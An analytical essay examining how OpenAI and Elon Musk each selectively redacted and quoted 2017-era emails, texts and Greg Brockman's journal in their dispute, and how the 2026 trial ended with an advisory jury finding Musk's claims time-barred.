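In March 2024, OpenAI hid Karpathy's name in the email that recommended Tesla as its "cash cow", so readers could not tell that the advice came from someone who worked for Musk at Tesla. OpenAI also masked Karpathy's estimate that DeepMind's costs were at most about half a billion dollars a year. In the same post, it claimed that the founders had expected to need "billions of dollars per year". Karpathy's estimate excluded compute, so it does not disprove that claim, but with it readers would have had a much lower figure for comparison. OpenAI may simply have been reluctant to publish guesses about a competitor's finances.

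The masking did not work well. Readers commenting on Schneier's security blog post *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* (2024) discussed guessing the hidden words with a language model. Maxwell Bland, who had studied ways to recover redacted text, wrote that the tool used to redact the Musk email leaked the number of characters. Another commenter noticed that the spaces between the hidden words were still visible. David Leppik was sceptical, because many names or phrases can fit the same gap. The emails in the court file have since made guessing at the DeepMind passage unnecessary.

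OpenAI redacted Musk's December 2018 email differently in its March and December 2024 posts. In March it hid his comparison of OpenAI with Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which Musk considered "hopelessly behind SpaceX". In December it showed the comparison but hid the sentence "And they are doing a lot more than this," which it had shown in March. Both times it removed the name of the person who Musk thought held humanity's future in his hands. The Tech Emails Files shows that the name was Demis, meaning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. OpenAI left the same name in another part of the December post, in a sentence about a possible "AGI dictatorship", so if it was trying to protect his privacy, it did so inconsistently.

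Hassabis was also the unnamed correspondent in the 2016 exchange about openness. He had written to Musk that open-sourcing AI might be "actually very dangerous", and Sutskever was responding to that argument. Because OpenAI had hidden his name, readers could not see that Musk and Sutskever were accepting part of a criticism from their main rival.

Other redactions look harmless. OpenAI blacked out the beginning of the August 2017 email in which Musk called the Dota victory "the triggering event". The hidden words were probably his invitation to the "haunted mansion", and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes a lawyer for OpenAI's side asking Musk about it at trial. The missing passage after Brockman's three-stage plan of 21 July is harder to judge, because The Verge's summaries of that exchange don't cover the rest of what Brockman wrote. They do include Musk's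 offer of free Teslas, which OpenAI also left out.

### Different versions of the same messages

OpenAI's version of the "Honest Thoughts" letter differs from the copy Musk's lawyers had filed a month earlier. In the court copy, Sutskever wrote that he and Brockman had been considering "our final commitment given the non-solicit agreement". OpenAI's version ends that phrase with "(even the non-solicit agreement)" instead. In OpenAI's wording, the two men seem to have been ready to accept a condition they disliked, whereas in the court copy the agreement is only background. They were close to committing in both versions, so the difference hardly affects the history.

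The court wording is more likely to be what Sutskever sent. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a separate transcription of the court document, also has "given". OpenAI's text shows signs of editing or retyping elsewhere. It capitalises the lower-case "i" in Altman's reply, changes the spelling of "judgements" and moves the "all" in Sutskever's hope that they could "work through them and all continue working together". None of this explains how "given" became "even", and OpenAI may have worked from a draft or another copy.

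The times of the replies also differ. OpenAI gives 2:17 pm on 20 September for all three. In the court copy, Musk broke off the talks at 2:17 and wrote at 3:08 that he was not issuing an ultimatum, and Altman answered at 9:17 the next morning. The court times are much more plausible, since three emails replying to one another are unlikely to have been sent in the same minute. OpenAI's times make Altman's support for the nonprofit look immediate, when it came 19 hours after Musk broke off the talks. This was probably a clerical mistake, since OpenAI also gives Brockman's email and Musk's reply the same time, 1:18 pm, in the July thread about China.

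According to OpenAI, Zilis wrote in a text on 4 September that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the company. A public transcription attributes the remark to Brockman. OpenAI's page uses the colour and position of each message to show who sent it, and copying only the words loses that information.

The conversation itself supports OpenAI. One person was confused about the board proposal, and the other answered that Musk had probably intended "your overrule provision" to apply. Brockman and Sutskever had asked for such a provision a week earlier, so "your" makes sense if Zilis was writing to Brockman. Whoever answered also seems to have made the remark about equity, and it was Zilis who regularly reported what Musk thought. It follows that Brockman, not Zilis, asked what power the shares would carry. OpenAI was careless with the wording even here, printing "moot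 point on having majority" in its narrative and "moot point of having majority" in the message itself.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and the response

OpenAI also published material that hurt it. The December post includes the whole section of the letter in which Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman's motives, and their admission that the prospect of money had influenced them. OpenAI deserves limited credit for this, because Musk had already filed the letter and reporters would have noticed if those passages were missing. OpenAI also left the passages out of the post's narrative, which quoted only what the two men had written to Musk.

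Brockman's email of 31 January 2018 is a better example of openness, since OpenAI itself appears to have made it public in a post. Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground, which Musk could cite as an example of the reassurance he said had deceived him. The email also helps OpenAI, because in it Brockman told Musk that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure.

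VentureBeat's *OpenAI intends to move to dismiss all claims of Elon Musk's lawsuit* described the March post as "largely a series of heavily redacted emails", but accepted that they seemed to show Musk not resisting a for-profit. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported that he had supported the for-profit and insisted that OpenAI raise billions. That summary merges two periods, as OpenAI had done by discussing them in the same part of its post. Musk supported a for-profit in 2017, when he expected to control it. At the end of 2018, when he had left and expected OpenAI to fail, he insisted that it raise billions.

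In December, Engadget thought it "pretty clear" that OpenAI was trying to show that Musk had once wanted what he was now asking a court to prevent. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported that Musk did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Altman had said of Musk at a conference the week before, "He's a competitor and we're doing well."

PC Gamer harshly criticized OpenAI's leaders after reading the case documents, but still thought they had a strong case for refusing to let Musk take total control. The best evidence for this is the "Honest Thoughts" letter, which both sides had made public by the end of 2024.

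## What Musk's filings left out, and the dispute over Brockman's journal

Musk also chose which documents to publish. A complaint is expected to argue only one side's case, but his included a history of OpenAI's founding, and he and Zilis swore to the truth of the November 2024 version. In a March 2025 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) summarised their central allegation, that Altman and Brockman "took advantage of Musk's altruism in order to lure him into funding" OpenAI. Documents that show what Musk wanted for himself in 2017 complicate that history.

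### The complaints of 2024

Musk's first complaint, in February 2024, quoted the email of 20 September 2017 in which he told the others to either continue as a nonprofit or do something on their own. The only email exchange he attached was from June 2015, so readers could not see the letter he was answering, in which Brockman and Sutskever objected to a company that he would have controlled. Without that letter, Musk looks like a donor defending a charity from colleagues who wanted a company.

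Musk filed the whole thread that November, along with other documents that hurt his case. The table lists the main damaging documents and who released them.

| Document | Why it hurts Musk | Who released it |
|---|---|---|
| Zilis's summary, 28 August 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever object to one person having absolute control | Musk, November 2024 |
| "Honest Thoughts" letter, 20 September 2017 | They warn that he could become a dictator | Musk, November 2024 |
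| His request to Altman, March 2019 | He knew about the for-profit arm | Musk, November 2024 |
| Karpathy's "cash cow" email and Musk's endorsement, early 2018 | He wanted OpenAI attached to Tesla | OpenAI, March 2024 |
| Texts between Brockman and Zilis, 4 September 2017 | He wanted 50% to 60% of the company | OpenAI, December 2024 |
| His board email, 13 September 2017 | He wanted four of the first seven seats | OpenAI, December 2024 |
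| Company registration, 15 September 2017 | His wealth manager had set up the new company | OpenAI, December 2024 |
| Birchall's email, August 2017 | He held back a donation during the talks | Trial exhibit, April 2026 |
| Cap table, September 2017 | He would have owned 51.20% | Trial exhibit, April 2026 |

The 2017 documents that Musk filed contain other people's worries about his control but not his actual terms, which appear in documents from OpenAI or the trial. Someone who read only his exhibits would have learned that two co-founders feared a dictatorship, but could have thought they were exaggerating.

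Musk had a practical reason to file the letter and Zilis's reports. His fraud claim rested on Altman's reply, in the same thread as the letter, that he remained "enthusiastic" about the nonprofit, and on what Zilis told Musk two days later. Musk could have quoted Altman's reply alone, and OpenAI would surely have pointed that out.

Neither side published the cap table in 2024, although Brockman had emailed a version of it to Musk and copied Altman. The table would have embarrassed both sides because it showed that Brockman and Sutskever had proposed giving Musk a majority.

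On 13 December, OpenAI released much of what Musk's filings had left out. Axios' *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk's lawsuit in court filing* (2024) reported that OpenAI argued in a filing the same day that Musk's own emails showed he had wanted to own and run a for-profit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers therefore had both sides' selections of emails when she refused Musk an injunction in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she found the emails to Musk "highly suggestive" but insufficient. She also saw evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

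### The call notes of September 2017

In January 2026 OpenAI reproduced three passages from a later filing by Musk alongside longer extracts from the quoted documents. The filing was probably his opposition to OpenAI's motion to end the case without a trial, because its exhibit numbers match those in the judge's order. OpenAI chose the passages, so they may not be typical of the filing, but they show how Musk's lawyers quoted the documents.

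In the first passage, the lawyers disclosed that the founders had discussed several ideas in 2017, including a for-profit arm and "collaborating with an existing company". The passage does not name Tesla or mention the majority stake and control that Musk had asked for. Instead, the lawyers wrote that Musk "insisted" that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor".

The quoted words come from notes of a call between Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, which Brockman presumably typed. In the notes, Musk says they have to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor". He says it would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something", and that they must tell the story without losing the "moral high ground".

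Sutskever then mentions keeping the nonprofit alongside a C corp, but prefers a new entity that is "beholden to the mission". Musk agrees this sounds better. He would not shut down the nonprofit, which "should still exist in some form". The call ends with Musk promising to work on the B-corp the next day.

So the "philanthropic endeavor" was the new company. Musk's lawyers wrote that he wanted OpenAI to "remain" one, which made a plan to change OpenAI sound like a defence of the charity. He can still fairly make the smaller claim that he wanted the company to have a charitable purpose.

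OpenAI's commentary on the notes is also inaccurate in places. OpenAI credits Sutskever, "not Elon", with suggesting that the company should have a connection to the mission, but Musk had called it essentially philanthropic before Sutskever spoke. OpenAI also wrote that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". The nonprofit controls the company today, but nobody on the call proposed that, and Musk wrote in his board email that month that he expected to have initial control himself.

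Gonzalez Rogers used the shortened quotation in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, writing that Musk "insisted throughout those discussions" that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". She included this among the facts that were undisputed unless she noted otherwise. Her account of 2017 does not mention that Musk wanted most of the shares or control of the board, and says only that his break with the others came "amid governance discussions".

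### Brockman's journal

The other two passages concern Brockman's journal. Cohen reported in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Brockman had kept it since 2010, typing on his laptop to work through decisions, and that Musk's lawyers had hundreds of pages. Brockman called the style "chain of thought" and told the jury that he wrote for himself.

The main entry is dated 6 November 2017. Musk's lawyers cited it as Exhibit 43, and at trial it became Exhibit 161. In it, Brockman first took notes of a conversation with Altman and Sutskever, marking who was speaking. He then recorded what he and Sutskever had concluded over breakfast, worked out what to tell Musk, and described the meeting with Musk afterwards. One line in the middle reads only "policy gradients", a method for training AI systems.

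By then Musk had stopped his quarterly payments and was urging the others to join Tesla. He also wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his conditions, which included two more board seats for him.

### "We truly want the b-corp"

Musk's lawyers wrote that his co-founders "secretly had other plans" and quoted Brockman's conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". They took this to mean that Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk they wanted to keep the nonprofit while privately wanting a company.

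Brockman then wrote that they also wanted to get back to work and that it was "not super clear how we get there". Tom's Hardware dropped the "not" in quoting this, which made his uncertainty read as a settled plan. Elsewhere in the entry, he wrote that a B-corp would have been their first choice, but that they "prefer the non-profit to tesla". Just before that, Sutskever had also said he could be happy at a nonprofit.

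The line is good evidence of what two men wanted that morning, but weaker evidence against Altman, who was not part of the conclusion they reached at breakfast. In the notes, he offers to "figure out the b-corp" if the other two would be unhappy without one, but he also wants Musk to stay on the board.

OpenAI answers that the preference "was not a secret" and that Musk and his staff knew about it. It says Brockman and Sutskever had asked Zilis in October whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible, and that she relayed his answer that it might be, but not for another six to nine months. OpenAI published no message to support this. Musk knew in September that they wanted a company, because he was negotiating with them over it. It is less clear whether he knew in early November that they still wanted one and might want it without him.

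### "Cannot say that we are committed"

Musk's lawyers introduced the next lines by writing that Brockman "privately fretted about concealing their plans". Brockman had written that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie."

Read on its own, the passage shows Brockman refusing to make a promise because he might break it. The next sentence, which Musk's lawyers left out, strengthens that reading because it shows him drafting something true to tell Musk. Brockman wrote that their statement had to be "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". He then estimated OpenAI's needs for 2018.

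OpenAI goes further and says that "committed" referred to Musk's conditions. This is plausible because Musk had demanded a "firm commitment to stay" in September. But the lie Brockman feared was about switching to a B-corp, so he was thinking about OpenAI's legal form as well as board seats and a promise not to leave.

It is harder to tell whether Brockman and Sutskever gave Musk the honest statement Brockman had drafted. According to Brockman's report of the meeting, which Gonzalez Rogers quotes, they told Musk they wanted "to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". This was true, but it was not a commitment, and it left out that they would have preferred a B-corp.

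According to Gonzalez Rogers, fraud under California law can consist of concealment or nondisclosure as well as a false statement. OpenAI's reply that "no one ever lied to Elon" therefore addresses only part of the accusation.

### "We want him out"

Further on, Brockman wrote that he was "not feeling so great about all of this" and that "the true answer is that we want him out." He could not imagine turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He added that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him", because they had still wanted the for-profit, "just without him".

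As OpenAI reproduces the filing, Musk's lawyers ended this quotation before "just without him". The missing words imply that there had been a plan for a for-profit with Musk. The judge quoted the sentence in full.

"Correctly" is the most damaging word in the entry, because Brockman had no reason to expect an accusation of dishonesty to be correct if Musk already knew what the others wanted. But Brockman was predicting what Musk could say if they went ahead, and he had not yet met with Musk that day, so he could still have decided to be more open with him. Fortune (2026) places the remark after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In OpenAI's extracts, however, the remark comes before Brockman's account of that day's meeting, and Cohen also reports that Brockman wrote the entry partly before and partly after seeing Musk.

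OpenAI admits that the founders "privately considered removing Elon from our board". It says his departure would have ended the deadlock over control and made it easier to raise money. They decided against it, and OpenAI quotes the same journal entry to explain why: "Ilya feeling like we morally should not be kicking elon out". Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes that Musk's lawyers asked Brockman in his deposition about Ilya Sutskever's concerns.

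The line hurts OpenAI mainly because, two months earlier, Brockman had let Musk believe that they were trying to keep working together. It is not dishonest in itself to want to remove a director who has stopped paying, is demanding more power and may be about to start a competitor.

### "Morally bankrupt"

Brockman was relieved after the meeting. Musk had doubted that they could raise the money but was "super supportive" of their trying. Brockman then wrote, "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him." He explained that stealing it meant converting "to a b-corp without him", which he called "pretty morally bankrupt". He added that Musk was "really not an idiot".

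Musk's lawyers read this as an advance admission that what OpenAI later did was wrong. OpenAI replies that Brockman and Sutskever thought it would be deceptive to accept Musk's conditions and then create a for-profit without his approval. They never accepted the conditions, so on OpenAI's account the remark describes something that never happened.

OpenAI's explanation fits the earlier line about a lie much better than this one. Here Brockman mentions neither conditions nor a promise. He calls the conversion wrong because it would be done "without him". He also says the thought came "from this", meaning the meeting at which Musk had just been generous to them.

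*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* connects the November entries with the plan to remove Musk from the board. This suggests another possible reading, in which stealing the nonprofit would mean voting him out and converting it afterwards. That fits the rest of the entry well, since Brockman had spent much of it considering whether they wanted Musk gone.

Zilis's 22 September report to Musk supports OpenAI on one point. She told him that Brockman and Sutskever were willing to continue with the nonprofit and knew, in The Verge's paraphrase, that they "would need to provide a guarantee" that they would not go off and do something else. No published document shows that they gave one. Any such guarantee would also have been to stay at OpenAI, which they could have done while turning it into a company.

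According to OpenAI's October 2025 motion, Musk based his fraud claim on Altman's "enthusiastic" email and Zilis's report that Brockman "would like to continue with the non-profit structure", not on that guarantee. OpenAI argued that these were "at best, expressions of present feeling", too vague to count as false statements of fact. This legal argument is reasonable, but it makes the journal more relevant, because a private journal is one of the few places to check what a person felt. On 6 November, 45 days after Zilis's report, Brockman preferred a B-corp. He may still have been sincere in September, when the only B-corp on offer had been one that Musk would control.

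Whether the founders later did what Brockman had called wrong depends on how one reads "steal" and "without him." They announced a for-profit 16 months after the entry, and Musk had no part in it. By then, though, he had left of his own accord, and Altman had sent him the term sheet and a draft of the announcement. The nonprofit also stayed in charge, so this was not a simple conversion. But it gave the new company its staff and nearly all its intellectual property, and Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about that transfer or about the details of the profit cap.

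OpenAI is therefore right that the founders do not appear to have broken a promise to accept Musk's conditions, but wrong to treat the "morally bankrupt" remark as only about such a promise.

### The gaps in OpenAI's version

OpenAI's January 2026 post, *The truth Elon left out*, restored important context, above all the statement Brockman meant to make to Musk, but it is selective too.

The extract containing the most disputed lines starts mid-thought. It has a cut, marked "[...]", between Brockman's prediction of a nasty fight and his account of Musk's answer at the meeting, which begins "he was like, ok". What Brockman and Sutskever said to Musk presumably comes just before that answer. The sentence Gonzalez Rogers quotes about getting results and raising funds in the nonprofit is not in any of OpenAI's extracts and probably belongs in the gap.

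This part of the entry matters most for a fraud claim. The missing text would help OpenAI a great deal if it shows that they told Musk they would prefer a B-corp, and it would help Musk if it shows that they talked only about the nonprofit. The sentence the judge quoted is closer to what would help Musk, but it may not cover everything they said.

OpenAI also quotes Brockman's ranking of his options and Sutskever's moral objection only in its commentary, without the surrounding text. It left out other entries altogether, including the one in which Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion, and one from a few days after the Musk meeting in which he wrote, "we've been thinking that maybe we should flip to a for profit".

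That later entry is in some ways worse for OpenAI than the lines it chose to explain. Brockman wrote it after telling Musk that they would raise money for the nonprofit, so he could not have been preparing for that conversation. The word "maybe" shows that they had not decided. In OpenAI's post, a for-profit next comes up with Musk in mid-January 2018, as part of the planned coin offering.

### What a private journal can prove

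The Los Angeles Daily Journal wrote that Brockman's journal became a "defining exhibit" because it recorded what an important executive privately believed before there was any litigation. His emails to Musk are weaker evidence of his intentions because he wanted something from Musk, whereas he had no reader to persuade in the journal.

Private writing can be hard to interpret because people who think by typing put down ideas that they reject a few lines later. Brockman's preferences shift within a single entry. It can also be hard to tell whose opinion he is recording. After noting that he had talked to Zilis, he writes that Musk will not risk his own money or give up on Mars, which could be Zilis's view, Brockman's, or both.

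The journal's timing also limits its value as evidence, because Musk had to show what the others intended when they reassured him. A November entry can suggest what Brockman intended in September, but it is much better evidence of what he meant by his later statements to Musk. The best statement to compare it with is his January 2018 email about trying to remain a nonprofit. He wrote that email after considering a for-profit for months, though it also mentioned Altman's new fundraising structure.

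The journal is almost useless as evidence about the years when Musk gave most of his money. He had made all his quarterly payments, about $25 million, before August 2017. Nothing Brockman wrote in November 2017 shows that he was insincere when he and Altman founded a charity in 2015. Even on Musk's reading of the journal, the 2017 assurances could have influenced only his later payments, which were for rent.

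Fortune called the notes Musk's "most damaging exhibit", but also reported a caution from Sam Brunson, the nonprofit law professor, that the case's framing might not fit nonprofit law. The word "steal" illustrates the difficulty, because a charity has no owner. Legally, nobody could steal OpenAI from Musk, even if Brockman may have felt guilty.

### The ruling that sent the case to a jury

At a hearing on 7 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). eWeek's *Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Over OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Heads to Trial* quotes her as saying there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given such assurances. She issued her written order on 15 January.

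OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, which is available only if the important facts are not in real dispute. The judge had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk and ask whether a jury could reasonably find for him. She did not have to decide which reading of the journal was right.

On the fraud claim, she wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk about the nonprofit. She cited the lines about commitment and about Musk's story being correct. She wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed because that would be "a lie". This summary left out his condition, "if three months later we're doing b-corp", which she had quoted earlier in the order. She did not quote his plan for an honest statement, although it was in the same exhibit.

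Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff overstated the ruling when he told Bloomberg Government that it confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances". Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) described the ruling more carefully, explaining that the notes had several possible meanings, some perhaps innocent and one that would support fraud.

Besides intent, Musk had to prove that he had believed the assurances and reasonably acted on them. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped his main donations a month before the September statements, and that he testified he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Gonzalez Rogers answered that the others had reassured him after he voiced doubts, and that he kept giving until September 2020. She thought a jury should decide whether he had relied on what they told him.

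She also let three other claims against OpenAI go forward: breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. The charitable trust claim depended much less on the journal. Musk said he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit, and she found a genuine dispute about whether he had attached those conditions. She dismissed two claims against Microsoft but let a third go forward, that it had helped OpenAI breach its duties.

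OpenAI's last argument was that Musk had sued too late. The fraud claim had a three-year limit and he had filed in August 2024, so he would lose if he had discovered the alleged fraud, or should have, before August 2021. OpenAI proposed two earlier dates: 2017, when he became suspicious, and 2019, when it announced the capped-profit company. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023, because OpenAI had made it gradually and Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit". Gonzalez Rogers left that question to the jury as well.

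## What the trial added and what the record still lacks

Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* explains that Gonzalez Rogers brought three of Musk's dozens of claims forward for an early trial because of their importance to the public. At that trial, in April and May 2026, Musk claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust created by his donations and had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them breach the trust. The jury did not have to decide whether anyone had defrauded him. Musk wanted the defendants to give up $134 billion.

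The founders' exchanges from 2015 to 2017 still mattered because a charitable trust depends partly on what the donor and the charity understood the money to be for. More than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days, and the lawyers introduced hundreds of exhibits. Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into liability and remedies phases and limited the jury to advising her, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*.

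### What testimony added to the emails

Musk and Altman disagreed least about the need for money. In October 2020 Altman defended OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft in a text to Musk, writing that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions" (exhibit 105). Musk had used almost the same words about Google in February 2018, when he recommended Tesla. Altman had a deal to justify, but Musk had already made the same argument to him.

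Altman told the jury that Musk had at one stage wanted 90% of the company, according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026). The texts and cap table from September 2017 put Musk's share lower, at between 50% and 60%. Musk may have demanded more in August, when by Brockman's account he rejected an equal split. But Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from nine years earlier, so the written figures are safer to rely on. They are also consistent with Sutskever's testimony about a majority stake.

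The clearest exhibit about promises is the June 2015 plan to which Musk replied "Agree on all". In it, Altman wrote that the technology "would be owned by the foundation" and that five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was not obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. The ownership line helps Musk, because in 2019 the nonprofit moved nearly all its intellectual property into the new partnership. However, Altman was describing an organisation that did not yet exist, and by November he had replaced the group of five with a different board.

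Cross-examination settled the meaning of two disputed passages. Musk conceded that he had spoken of committing up to $1 billion, and Brockman conceded that personal wealth had mattered to him. Brockman also testified that OpenAI's mission was his first priority. He had a clear motive to tell the jury that, but his and Sutskever's offer in September 2017 to give up their equity lends it some support.

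Some of the new exhibits show that a friendly email is weak evidence of what its writer thought of the recipient. On New Year's Day 2018, Sutskever called Musk the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world" and thanked him for pushing OpenAI to build custom hardware (exhibit 98). Brockman wrote to Musk the same day that "it's an honor to work alongside you" (exhibit 99). Eight weeks earlier, Brockman had written in his journal that he and Sutskever wanted Musk out. He may have changed his mind after Musk encouraged their fundraising, or he may have been keeping an important donor happy.

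The new exhibits also reflect poorly on Musk. In June 2017, while he was co-chair of OpenAI, he wrote that he had hired Karpathy away from it and that its people were "gonna want to kill me" (exhibit 773). Three months later, the terms under negotiation included a promise by Brockman and Sutskever not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left.

### Quoting in court and quoting in a post

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 106, when one side introduces all or part of a statement, the other side can require it to introduce any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time. Jurors then get the missing words without waiting for the other side's turn. The other side can do this even if the missing part would normally be excluded as hearsay, meaning a second-hand statement. Since December 2023, the rule has covered unrecorded spoken statements as well as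 written ones.

Several of the cuts made in 2024 and 2026 are the kind the rule addresses. In court, Musk's lawyers could have insisted on including the words "but this will change quickly" after his remark about "initial control", and OpenAI's lawyers could have insisted on including the line that follows Brockman's worry about "a lie". Readers of a blog post have no such right and often cannot tell that anything is missing.

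The judge decides what fairness requires under the rule, so a party cannot use it to put a whole journal or mailbox into evidence. The rule also does not bring in a passage that neither side wants the jury to see.

A trial also lets lawyers question the person who wrote a document. Zilis testified, which matters because her reports to Musk are the main record of what Brockman, Sutskever and Altman were thinking at two important moments in 2017. Readers cannot tell which phrases were theirs and which were hers, but a lawyer could ask her. Lawyers also have to answer for their own mistakes at trial. On the last day of testimony, Musk's lawyer Molo and OpenAI's lawyer Savitt argued before the judge about whether to correct a misstatement by Molo. But nobody could make OpenAI explain why its copy of the "Honest Thoughts" letter differed from the one in the court file.

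But Gonzalez Rogers also kept some material out of the trial. She would not let Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher whom Musk called as an expert, use the word "extinction", because she thought it would prejudice the jury. The founders had talked about that danger from the beginning, and it was part of why they cared so much about who controlled AGI. Atkins (2026) reported in *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty* that she also criticised Toberoff for "waste of time" testimony about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI. Jurors heard what was relevant to three legal claims, which cover less than the history of OpenAI.

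In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates" and said that all the documents corroborated Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The documents do support OpenAI on Musk's demand for control, but her claim was too broad. Brockman wrote in his journal that Musk could "correctly" accuse the others of not being honest with him, and in the "Honest Thoughts" letter Brockman and Sutskever said they could not fully trust Altman's judgment. Molo was also wrong when he told the jurors that the defendants could not win unless the jury believed Altman, because the jurors could decide the case on whether Musk had sued in time, mostly from messages he had sent or received.

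### What Musk knew about the for-profit, and when

According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning to making money behind his back. OpenAI answered that he had known about the for-profit for years and had sued too late. This defence probably explains why so many of the trial exhibits date from after Musk left the board.

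The time limit for such claims generally runs from when the plaintiff discovered, or should have discovered, the wrong. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. The Ringer (2026) mistakenly swaps the two periods. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft on 14 November. Counting back from those filings gives the three cut-off dates that The American Bazaar lists. OpenAI had to show that the harm Musk complained of came before them.

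The table puts those dates among the messages. The exhibit numbers come from Field.

| Date | What Musk received or wrote | Exhibit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2018 | Zilis describes a plan for investment with capped returns | |
| April 2018 | Zilis expects the first round to be largely Hoffman's money, and says Adam D'Angelo is ready to take Musk's board seat | 233 |
| July 2018 | Zilis updates him on the funding round | 819 |
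| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends the term sheet | 236 |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends a draft of the announcement | 239 |
| March 2019 | Zilis points him to the lines about his own past role | 862 |
| 11 March 2019 | Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in the company | |
| April 2019 | Altman asks for time to talk about Microsoft's investment | 869 |
| September 2020 | Musk posts that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" | PX251 |
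| October 2020 | Altman explains the Microsoft licence, and later asks for advice on Microsoft's next investment | 105, 252 |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for breach of charitable trust** | |
| **14 November 2021** | **Cut-off for the claim against Microsoft** | |
| **5 August 2022** | **Cut-off for unjust enrichment** | |
| October 2022 | Musk texts Altman, "This is a bait and switch" | 296 |
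| May 2023 | Musk arranges for his lawyer to inspect OpenAI's documents | 355 |

Musk knew of the for-profit plan a year before OpenAI announced it. In November 2018 he told Gabe Newell that he was getting "verbal and email updates every few weeks" from Altman (exhibit 844). The following March, Altman's draft already stated that Musk had left the board and was not involved in the new partnership. Musk also wanted a clear statement that he had no financial interest. He asked for this because of how the news would make him look, and the request shows he understood that other people would have such an interest.

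Musk could still have known that the company existed without knowing the full extent of the change. He may not have studied the term sheet he received, and The Verge headlined one courtroom update "Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?" Gonzalez Rogers had also found no evidence that Altman told him some of the details. In texts from May 2023, Musk wanted his lawyer to "understand the relationship between all the companies" and the original charity, which is consistent with his argument that he understood the full change only that year.

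The messages from autumn 2020 are the hardest for Musk to explain. OpenAI had just given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, its new language model. Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". When Altman defended the deal in private, Musk replied that it was a mistake to be or seem hypocritical, and added, "At least change the name." So about ten months before the earliest cut-off date, he believed that a commercial partner had captured OpenAI and that it no longer deserved its name.

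Musk's best reply is that the scale changed only in January 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. A donor might reasonably tolerate a small commercial arm and sue over a very large one. But that concerns how bad the conduct was, while the time limit depends on when Musk had enough information to bring a claim. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified that Musk never told him the investments violated any commitment.

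In October 2022 Musk sent Altman an article about OpenAI's talks with Microsoft and wrote that he was "disturbed" to see a valuation of $20 billion. He then wrote, "This is a bait and switch," his clearest written accusation. He sued 22 months later, so all three claims would have been filed on time if he had first discovered the alleged wrong in October 2022.

Altman agreed that it "feels bad" but said he had seen no alternative to the capped-profit structure, given how much capital OpenAI needed. He also told Musk that "we offered you equity when we established the cap profit, which you didn't want". If that is right, Musk could have become an investor in the company he later sued over. His March 2019 request is consistent with his having turned down shares, but Field's list of exhibits contains no written offer, so the evidence for the offer is Altman's own text.

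### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had waited too long. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims. In an April filing, she had called it "highly likely" that she would accept such a finding, The Durango Herald reported. After the verdict she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

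The jurors needed to answer only two of the verdict form's eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). Those two concerned the time limits for claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The claim against Microsoft failed automatically because it depended on the claim that OpenAI had breached a trust.

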